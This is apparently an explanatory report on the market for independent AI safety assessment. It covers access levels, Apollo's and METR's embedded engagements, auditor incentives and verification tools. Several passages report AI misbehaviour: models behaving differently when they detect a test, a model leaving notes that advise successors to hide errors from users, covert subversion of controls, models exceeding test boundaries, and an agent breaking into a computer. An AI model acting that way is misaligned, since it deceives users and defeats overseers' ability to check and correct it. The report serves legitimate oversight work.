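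*Audit and certification* has far more potential buyers, and each engagement needs staff, so even a large certifier cannot cut its prices very far by taking on more clients. That leaves room for many suppliers, which is consistent with the 19 firms that had sought or nearly completed UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 by late 2025. Some parts of the market are much harder to enter. Karner and colleagues found that British police organisations kept returning to the same few vendors, because these had already passed security vetting and the police could not describe sensitive needs to others. Vetting is another fixed cost that a new firm must bear before it knows whether it will win any work.

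*Testing and protection software* also has many buyers, but serving one more customer costs very little. If each additional customer cost $2,000 to serve instead of $200,000, a seller with 600 customers would have an average cost of $10,000 per customer, compared with $2,800 for a seller with 6,000. Large sellers can therefore undercut small ones even in a big market. Gartner sees many start-ups entering some kinds of AI security software but expects larger companies to acquire many of them.

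*Technical verification tools* are expensive to develop and have almost no regular customers. If a tool cost $4.8 million to develop and had six buyers, its maker would have to charge each one $800,000 to recover that money, plus the cost of installation. Until more developers or governments want such tools, their makers will depend mostly on grants and on investors willing to wait.

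## How assessors get access to the systems they assess

Only the developer can give an assessor access to an unreleased model, whereas the assessor can hire specialists and rent computers from many suppliers. The developer also limits what even a skilled assessor can find by deciding how long access lasts, which records the assessor may read and which employees it may question.

Lack of time alone can seriously limit an assessment. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent company is suing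 OpenAI over copyright, but the researchers' own report also acknowledged the problem.

### Four kinds of access

Researchers sort access to AI models into four types, which are similar to the ways someone might inspect a used car. They might take it for a drive, plug in a diagnostic reader, open up the engine or ask for the service records.

*Black-box access* lets an assessor send messages to a model and read the replies, as any customer can. One harmful reply proves that a fault exists, but a clean result doesn't prove that there is none. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 5,000 attempts, an assessor who tries 1,000 times has an 82% chance of seeing no failure, while a million such requests from the public would produce about 200. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

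*Gray-box access* adds some information about how the model reaches its reply, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word or the reasoning it writes before answering. The probabilities might reveal the one-in-5,000 risk even if all 1,000 replies were harmless. The reasoning might show that the model refused only because the request looked like a test, although written reasoning can be incomplete. All four developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) let METR read their models' raw reasoning.

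With *white-box access*, an assessor can examine and change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The assessor could briefly retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and so learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy. This gives better evidence about hidden abilities, but the assessor cannot learn from the weights how the company uses the model or who monitors it.

*Outside-the-box access* covers the material around the model, including training data, code, internal test results and conversations with staff. An assessor needs it to judge a company's conduct or to explain why a model behaves as it does. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist being shut down, gives an example in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. If a model does well on a shutdown test, only the developer's records can show whether the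 developer trained it to pass.

A thorough assessment needs access to both records and the model, because an assessor with only records cannot test whether they are accurate. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade whole audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, the best practice they could find in January 2026, an assessor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 requires more non-public information and a broader examination of the company. Only at Level 4 could an assessor rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

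### One engagement, from contract to publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside assessors into his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has explained the terms of its agreement in some detail.

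An engagement begins with an agreed scope. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to the terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi. They will look for *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, for instance by weakening the controls on its successor. Apollo will test four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
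- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

To test the claim about training, an assessor can study records of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for good results. If the model earned an average reward of 0.8 when it hid a mistake and 0.3 when it admitted one, training would have encouraged it to hide mistakes, whatever its developers intended. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a similar case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

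The other claims need different evidence. If Apollo fails to provoke subversion, that result is only as convincing as the attacks it tried. The claim about internal use depends on complete logs. To test detectability, an assessor could plant 50 known examples and count how many OpenAI's monitors catch. If the monitors caught 45, about a tenth of similar attempts might go unnoticed.

OpenAI will give Apollo the relevant training code and data, along with the rewards and available reasoning from reinforcement learning. Apollo can also query intermediate versions of the models. But it may look only at agreed models and periods, so it could miss something that happened a month before those periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it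 is unfavourable.

Interviews have tighter conditions. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else raises relevant confidential information, Apollo must stop the conversation and go through OpenAI. Apollo can publish what an approved employee says only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had stopped working for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs. If Apollo couldn't see those logs and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer said.

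Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and both will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but again it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, since a passage can be both embarrassing and confidential. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions may protect readers better, because it doesn't depend on knowing OpenAI's motives. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the committee that oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board will have access to the full reports and can speak to the assessors directly.

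### How the terms differ

Access terms vary widely between assessors, even at the same developer. The table draws on thezvi, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Subversion | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
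| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, test results and staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |
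| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Limited to a narrow review | Anthropic must approve |

METR's arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic offer the clearest comparison. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed. The two organizations have not yet agreed on the scope of a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. At Anthropic, METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models, but Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

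METR is the only assessor at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Assessors at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level will receive more information and will not need permission. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current review.

Critics of OpenAI's programme say that it falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She says interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows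 its own safety practices.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company, have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A Transluce follow-up planned for early 2027 would examine how test results affect decisions to release a model, and would meet part of thezvi's objection. OpenAI's present terms still give assessors much less access than an employee has, and Anthropic's terms for METR come considerably closer to that level.

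### The dismissed employees

Between Altman's promise and the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with METR, TecnoAndroid reports.

The researchers say the company is retreating from its promise. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations, called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni described seeing assessors negotiate over small improvements in access during the week of the dismissal. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

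Both accounts could be true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may have been narrowing its promise. The published accounts don't establish exactly what the three researchers shared, or whether METR had a right to see it.

thezvi expects the dismissals, whether or not they were justified, to discourage other employees from talking to assessors. Apollo's terms add to the risk because Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list. Such an employee is therefore likely to reveal a concern to OpenAI by raising it with Apollo. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would remove much of this risk.

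### Why developers can set the terms

An assessor of frontier models can work with only a handful of developers and needs repeated access to their systems. METR's *Updates* lists six assessments at Anthropic and two at OpenAI between March and early November 2026. METR takes no money from developers, but it still depends on them for access. METR discloses that it also uses large amounts of free computing credit from them.

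Suppose an assessor expects eight more engagements with a developer but sees a one-in-four chance that the developer would stop inviting it if it published an unflattering finding. Publishing would then lose it two engagements on average. A developer that dropped the assessor would risk some bad publicity and have to find a replacement. An honest assessor would still publish evidence of a serious danger, but it might leave out a minor criticism that it could not fully prove.

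METR says in its Frontier Risk Report that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on customers noticing which sellers stay quiet, which a silent exit would prevent. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier agreements that required METR to submit reports for approval.

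A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argues that nobody should call the Hugging Face report independent, because OpenAI had the power to redact it and limit future access. This may be too harsh, because having the power to punish an assessor is different from using it. But readers can't easily tell whether the assessor softened a finding to avoid punishment.

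Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, while admitting the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank cannot send its regulator's examiners away. The White House accord makes it harder for a developer to refuse every assessor, but the developer can still refuse a particular one. More competition could make this worse, because developers could look for the assessor that asks for the least access.

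### What assessors can do in return

Assessors can offer developers credibility. After a public failure, a favourable report is valuable only if people believe its author would have published an unfavourable one, so METR's reputation gives it more bargaining power than an unknown firm would have. Assessors can also withhold that credibility. In *Scheming research*, Apollo Research lists the models it has examined and states that it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which warns readers not to mistake its involvement for approval.

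Public statements about limits help readers judge how much to rely on a report. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) discloses in a footnote that OpenAI asked for a reference to an unpublished draft to be removed, and that the edit did not change the conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that the Anthropic report it examined relies substantially on non-public evidence.

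Assessors don't always get the right to disclose everything they find. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo's terms in November allowed more disclosure.

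Joint standards could stop developers from playing assessors off against one another. If five assessors can do the same job and only four insist on the right to disclose redactions, a developer that dislikes this condition can hire the fifth. If all five insist, the developer must accept the condition or go without an assessment.

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set such common terms in its standard, AEF-1. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that the standard covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, and that METR staff contributed to it. Later proposals from researchers and assessors suggest what demanding rules on each subject would involve.

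More than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter about embedded assessors in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives their minimum conditions for independence. Frontier developers should not own or govern the assessor or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. These conditions would not stop a developer from excluding an assessor whose findings it disliked.

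METR argued in October that assessors of unreleased models should ideally be able to use the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. By that standard, limiting assessors to a list of approved models and interviewees is a serious restriction. METR also asked for timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. Its agreement with Anthropic, announced the day after this proposal, lets it question redactions publicly. METR and Anthropic had been negotiating for weeks, so the proposal may have reflected terms METR had already won.

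The strength of a voluntary standard depends on how many assessors insist on it, and large consultancies could take work that the specialists refuse. AEF-1 has also not settled the terms of embedded work, since OpenAI was still saying a year later that such work had no standards.

### Secrets, security and staff time

Developers have good reason to limit access, because details of a model's architecture or training can be very valuable to a competitor, and an assessor may work for several competitors at once. Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding architecture, though it says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. But the same information can matter for judging a model's risks.

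Assessors reply that they can keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. METR's team at Anthropic works separately from other METR staff, including those on other Anthropic projects. Such barriers make leaks less likely but leave fewer people able to check the team's reasoning. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site, or having an AI system summarise it. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms.

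Security has been a stronger argument for controlling assessors' access since the summer of 2026. Tests of hacking ability sometimes require a model with weakened safeguards, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries during tests at two outside partners. Bringing the assessors to the model can reduce this risk. Researchers from METR and Redwood did their summer tests on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. But working on a developer's premises and computers makes it easier for the developer to see what the assessors are looking for.

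Giving assessors access also takes staff time. Anthropic once said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support. In the discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, somebody familiar with the work recalled struggling to keep a model available to METR while Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran it. The same person proposed that once ten people at a developer can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. Giving assessors company laptops and ordinary internal tools, as Anthropic now does, may avoid some of the work of building separate access.

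People who test models without a contract may be breaking the terms of use. A researcher who tries to trick the bank's chatbot into revealing a customer's balance, for example, could lose their account or face a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create *safe harbours*, rules that protect good-faith testers who follow established practices. The rules might require testers to report a flaw privately and stop once they have shown that it exists. They also warn against leaving a gap in liability. If a tester's AI agent broke into a stranger's computer, as happened in several of the 2026 incidents, the stranger should still be able to seek compensation.

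A safe harbour would mostly protect black-box testing, because it would not give assessors access to a developer's records or unreleased models. It could still help assessors negotiate for access, because an assessor that was refused could test the public version without permission and publish the results.

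## Tools that check claims about chips, models and computations

Verification tools can check anything from a chip's location to whether a bank's chatbot still runs on the model that an assessor tested. The two highest assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would need such tools. Some are commercial products, but the most rigorous are still prototypes.

### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* lets someone verify remotely what software a computer is running. It relies on *hashes*, short codes calculated from files. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical.

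In the version described by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, a program on the server requests measurements of the chip's firmware (its basic built-in software) and settings. The chip signs the measurements with a secret key, and a certificate that traces back to Nvidia shows that the key is genuine. Nvidia's online service then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

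A pass shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product whose firmware nobody has altered. It doesn't show which model the chip is running. To prove that, the developer would have to use attested software that loads the model and adds a hash of its weights to the signed statement. If the assessor recorded the same hash in March, the bank would know that this machine holds the tested model. The developer could still attest one machine and answer the bank from another, so the attested machine must also hold the key that encrypts the bank's connection. The hash should also cover the developer's hidden instructions and filters, because changing those can change the chatbot's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

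Attestation is fast, but users have to trust the chip maker and the design of its protected hardware, as Xia, Xu and Wang note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). A thief who extracted a chip's key could use it to sign false statements. Other sellers of attestation cannot easily avoid depending on Nvidia when they check its chips. Intel's service, for example, checks evidence from a server's main processor but sends evidence from an Nvidia chip to Nvidia.

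### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that can sign messages can also help show where it is. The US government is the main party interested in this, because it restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and wants to catch smugglers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. If the signal includes a fresh random number for the chip to sign, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

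Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal had at most 5 ms to travel each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km:

*greatest distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2 = 10 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km*

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip's owner says the chip is in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Shenzhen, where vendors have openly sold restricted Nvidia chips, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms over fibre. A reply in 10 ms therefore rules out Shenzhen, but a reply in 30 ms proves little, because a slow network in Johor could also cause it. A cheat might use a radio link, which is faster than fibre and carries signals about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious checker would therefore assume that a chip replying in 10 ms could be up to 1,500 km away,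 which still rules out Shenzhen.

Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Even so, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the best possible accuracy is about 20 miles, as Voltgrid News reports in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That isn't enough to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not catch a Chinese company that rented one in Malaysia over the internet. And a well-resourced adversary might make a smuggled chip seem to be in a permitted place, for instance by copying its key to a computer there.

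### Nvidia's tracking software and the law

Nvidia's own product for this purpose is Fleet Intelligence, which it first presented as an opt-in service to help data centres monitor power use and errors. Nvidia developed it with feedback from early customers, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out AI chips would have to use it, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software is free and already covers more than 100,000 chips. Customers can use it to show US export officials which chips they have and where they are.

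EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the software judges location partly from communication delay, although Nvidia's introduction to the tool mentions no such check. Fleet Intelligence can attest only the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor but not attest the H100 chips on sale in Shenzhen, which belong to the older Hopper generation. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than of the chips, since Transformer reports that delay-based location checks have been successfully demonstrated on H100s.

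The customer installs the software, and a smuggler would presumably skip installing it or remove it. Nvidia could then notice that a chip had stopped reporting but could not switch the chip off, because the software only monitors, according to TechSpot. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what will happen to companies that refuse.

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips. He also worried about the extra delay for honest buyers.

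US law may soon create more demand. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. Supporters said the bill would require location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the committee's version did not require companies to build in location tracking and let some existing business practices count as security measures.

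Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had still to pass. The act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. If the act passes, chip makers might satisfy it by keeping good records, without measuring signal delays. An independent firm selling location checks would also have to compete with a free product from the company that controls the chips' certificates.

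### Detecting a changed model

In *model fingerprinting*, a tester sends questions to a model and uses statistics to judge whether the answers come from the same source as an earlier set of answers. A single answer is not enough, because models normally vary their wording. The method needs no help from the chip maker.

Project VAIL, a San Francisco start-up, runs a service of this kind called Stability Monitor. Its chief executive, Manish Shah, previously co-founded the data company LiveRamp, according to the podcast Resilient Cyber. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, explain how it works. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how far apart the old and new answers are:

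*energy distance = 2 × average gap between old and new answers − average gap among old answers − average gap among new answers*

If answers within each set typically differ by 1.0, and old answers differ from new ones by 1.3, the distance is 2 × 1.3 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 0.6. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the program mixes all the answers and splits them at random many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits produce a distance of at least 0.6, chance is an unlikely explanation. The program combines evidence from successive fingerprints before it reports a change.

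In Leshin and colleagues' tests, the fingerprinting method detected a different model family, a new version, a compressed version and new operating software at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. An assessor could record a fingerprint in March, and the bank could compare it with another in June, without seeing inside the model.

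Harmless changes can also trigger an alert. In December 2025 Stability Monitor reported a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. A month earlier, almost every fingerprint of one model at another host, DeepInfra, had triggered an alert, while the model had shown no changes at its creator, Moonshot. After an alert, the bank would still have to ask the company what had happened. A dishonest company might also recognise the fixed prompts and send only those to the original model.

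A host that charges for an expensive model might answer 10% of requests with a cheaper one, which is less obvious than replacing the model entirely. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusting for the host's temperature setting. The test counts the answers that score more than three standard deviations above the expected value, and an unusually high count triggers an alarm. A test with 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

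When a tenth of the answers were replaced, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was an older version of the same model, it never did. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 apparently honest services. At that rate, an honest host tested daily would fail about 25 times a year, so one alarm should lead to more tests rather than an accusation. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, which anyone can download for an open model but the bank cannot get for a frontier developer's closed model.

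Customers of open models have reason to check what they are being served. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier research in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not statistically match those from the published weights. Compressing a model to save money can cause such a mismatch, so this doesn't prove fraud, but customers may not have known about the compression. Working out a model's origin is harder than noticing a mismatch. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, tested 182 model variants and found that ordinary use could help to screen for descendants of a known model but could not identify exactly which one was running. Even the screening required the service to reveal a probability for each word or word fragment, and a provider can withhold this gray-box information.

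### Cryptographic proofs

The bank could get a much firmer answer from a cryptographic proof. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that locks in the model's weights without revealing them. Whenever the model responds to a message, the developer can produce a *zero-knowledge proof* that those weights and that message led to that response. The bank can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds without seeing the weights.

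The bank's computer checks the result without repeating the calculation. Much of a model's work is adding up enormous numbers of products, and a technique called *sumcheck* checks each sum with a short series of random challenges to the developer. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. A developer that reported a false total would almost certainly give an inconsistent reply in one of the rounds.

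Producing the proof is far more expensive, since it has to account for every intermediate result. AI chips are also designed for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while some proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. Xia and colleagues compare the costs of several systems:

| System | What it proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes |
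| DeepProve | A whole answer from GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | Up to 174 tokens a minute |
| Attestable | Answers from Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |

The systems use different hardware and security settings, so these figures are not directly comparable. Attestable's 53 tokens a second is the most striking because it is faster than most people read. But the company measured it with one request at a time, and a commercial service handles many at once on the same chip.

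At zkLLM's speed, proving 5,000 daily conversations of 2,048 tokens each would take more than 1,100 hours on one chip, or about a day on 46 chips. The bank could instead request proofs for 50 conversations chosen at random, which would take about 11 hours. If the developer had used another model for 10% of the conversations, the chance that all 50 checks would miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. The developer must send its answers before it learns which ones the bank will check.

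*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves work by proving less. The developer commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation. The checker then follows a few random paths from the answer back to the original message and tests the arithmetic along them. This cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. But the method is designed to detect a substantially different model, not every small error. It also reveals some information about the model, which makes it less attractive to developers with secrets to protect. The researchers work at universities and at Offchain Labs, a blockchain company.

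Proofs can also support claims about training. The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) can certify that a finished model reaches a claimed score on text chosen by an auditor. The proof for a 13-billion-parameter model on a 512-token test took 131 seconds, and proof time grew much more slowly than model size. The proof doesn't show how the developer reached that score, so it could not replace Apollo's examination of OpenAI's training records.

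Even a perfect proof shows only that the committed model gave an answer, not that the answer is correct or the model is safe. Many proof systems first convert the model's numbers into a simpler format, which may slightly change how the model behaves, so an assessor should test the converted version. The bank also needs someone it trusts to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model tested in March.

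### Who can sell these tools

Attestation and Nvidia's monitoring software are in commercial use. Fingerprinting is in early use. Stability Monitor publishes live results, but little is public about Project VAIL's funding or paying customers. Delay-based location checks from independent suppliers are still at the demonstration stage, as are cryptographic proofs for models as large as those frontier developers sell.

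An independent seller has the most freedom with fingerprinting, because it can start with an ordinary customer account. The model provider can still close the account or ban such tests in its terms of use. A seller of cryptographic proofs doesn't need Nvidia's keys, but it must persuade the developer to run its software and pay for the extra computing, even though the bank gets most of the benefit.

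## Who pays the assessor and what that does to the findings

Paid assessors of frontier models, like sellers of cryptographic proofs, usually sell to the developer whose claims are in question. An arrangement in which the company under examination chooses and pays its examiner is called *auditee-pays*. It is normal in financial auditing, where it has worried regulators for decades. In *Who Watches the Watchers?* (2020), Lee and Crenshaw, then both commissioners of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, quote the law professor Lynn Stout as saying that people who choose their own watchdog are "not going to choose the toughest animal around."

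### What honesty costs an assessor

An assessor that reports a serious fault may lose the client. If it hides the fault, it keeps the client but risks a scandal that drives away the others. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that large audit firms are more independent because they have more to lose in such a scandal. In simplified form, an assessor that cares only about money will report the fault if:

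*chance of being caught hiding it × future profit from all other clients > future profit from this client*

Suppose each client is worth $1 million in future profit, an assessor that reports a client's fault loses that client, and one caught hiding it loses all its other clients. If the chance of being caught is 10%, an assessor with six clients risks $5 million by hiding the fault, an average loss of $0.5 million. Reporting it would lose $1 million, so the assessor makes more money by keeping quiet. An assessor with 40 clients risks $39 million, an average loss of $3.9 million, so it reports the fault. Reporting would be more profitable for the small assessor only if the chance of being caught were above 20%, while 3% would be enough for the large one.

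DeAngelo also explained why an existing client is so valuable, as Simunic and Stein (1986) summarise in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. Auditors bid below cost to win a client and recover the loss in later years, once they know the client's business and can work more cheaply. The client can take those later profits away by leaving early, which gives it power over the auditor. Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall in this way. The assumption seems safer for AI, since an assessor must learn a developer's unusual internal systems before it can question them.

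The argument is weaker in assuming that other clients will abandon a dishonest assessor, because some may prefer one. If 30 of the large assessor's 39 other clients would stay after a scandal, its expected loss falls to $0.9 million, and it too gains by hiding the fault. *Contagious Deregulation*, a study of US grant audits, found this kind of leniency after a reform freed smaller grants from audits. The affected auditors lost fewer than two clients each on average. They then competed for the remaining work by going easier on clients, and negative audits of larger grants became rarer.

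However, Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite research in which auditors reported more conservatively on clients that were large relative to the local office. Perhaps those auditors feared that a failure at their biggest client would ruin them. Dependence on a client is therefore a reason to examine an assessor's work more closely, but not proof that the work is biased.

### One client in six

Accountants' rules treat heavy dependence on one client's fees as a threat to an auditor's independence. The international ethics code requires extra safeguards when one listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, and Britain's ethical standard for auditors sets a limit of 10% for such clients.

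An assessor that served only the six signatories of the White House accord, and charged them equally, would get 16.7% of its income from each, which is above both the 15% and 10% limits. It would need to earn 10% of its income elsewhere to bring each share down to 15%, and 40% elsewhere to bring each down to 10%. Unequal fees would make the largest share higher. If one developer commissioned four engagements a year and the other five commissioned one each at the same price, the first would supply 44% of the assessor's income.

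A large consultancy can easily find other income by testing banks' chatbots or certifying their management systems, but a small group that specialises in studying whether models deceive their developers has much less to sell to a bank.

### Shopping for an opinion

Honest assessors can still mislead the public if their client decides which reports to publish. Credit rating agencies grade the risk of bonds and usually take their fees from the companies that issue them. In the financial crisis of 2008, complex products with top ratings failed on a huge scale. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp published a model of these agencies in 2009. In the model, ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest, because issuers collect several ratings and publish only the highest. The problem is worse for complex products, because honest agencies disagree more about them.

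An AI developer could hire several honest assessors and publish only the most favourable report. If a model has a serious fault and each of three assessors independently has a 20% chance of missing it, the developer has a 49% chance of getting a clean report to publish. With a simple product, where each assessor has only a 1% chance of missing the fault, the chance is 3%.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models credit rating agencies that may inflate their ratings to win business. In the model, ratings become more inflated when more investors take them at face value, or when an agency has less reputation to lose. Two agencies can also serve investors worse than one, because the issuer can shop for the more favorable rating. A second assessor of frontier models might therefore not improve the findings, even though it would raise the cost of each engagement.

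One proposed remedy for credit ratings is to make the issuer pay before it learns its rating and to publish every rating. For AI, a developer and its assessor could announce each engagement and fix the fee before work begins, so that people would notice if no report appeared. METR's first Frontier Risk Report lacked that protection because any developer could withdraw from it silently.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

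The best evidence that payment changes findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the regulator.

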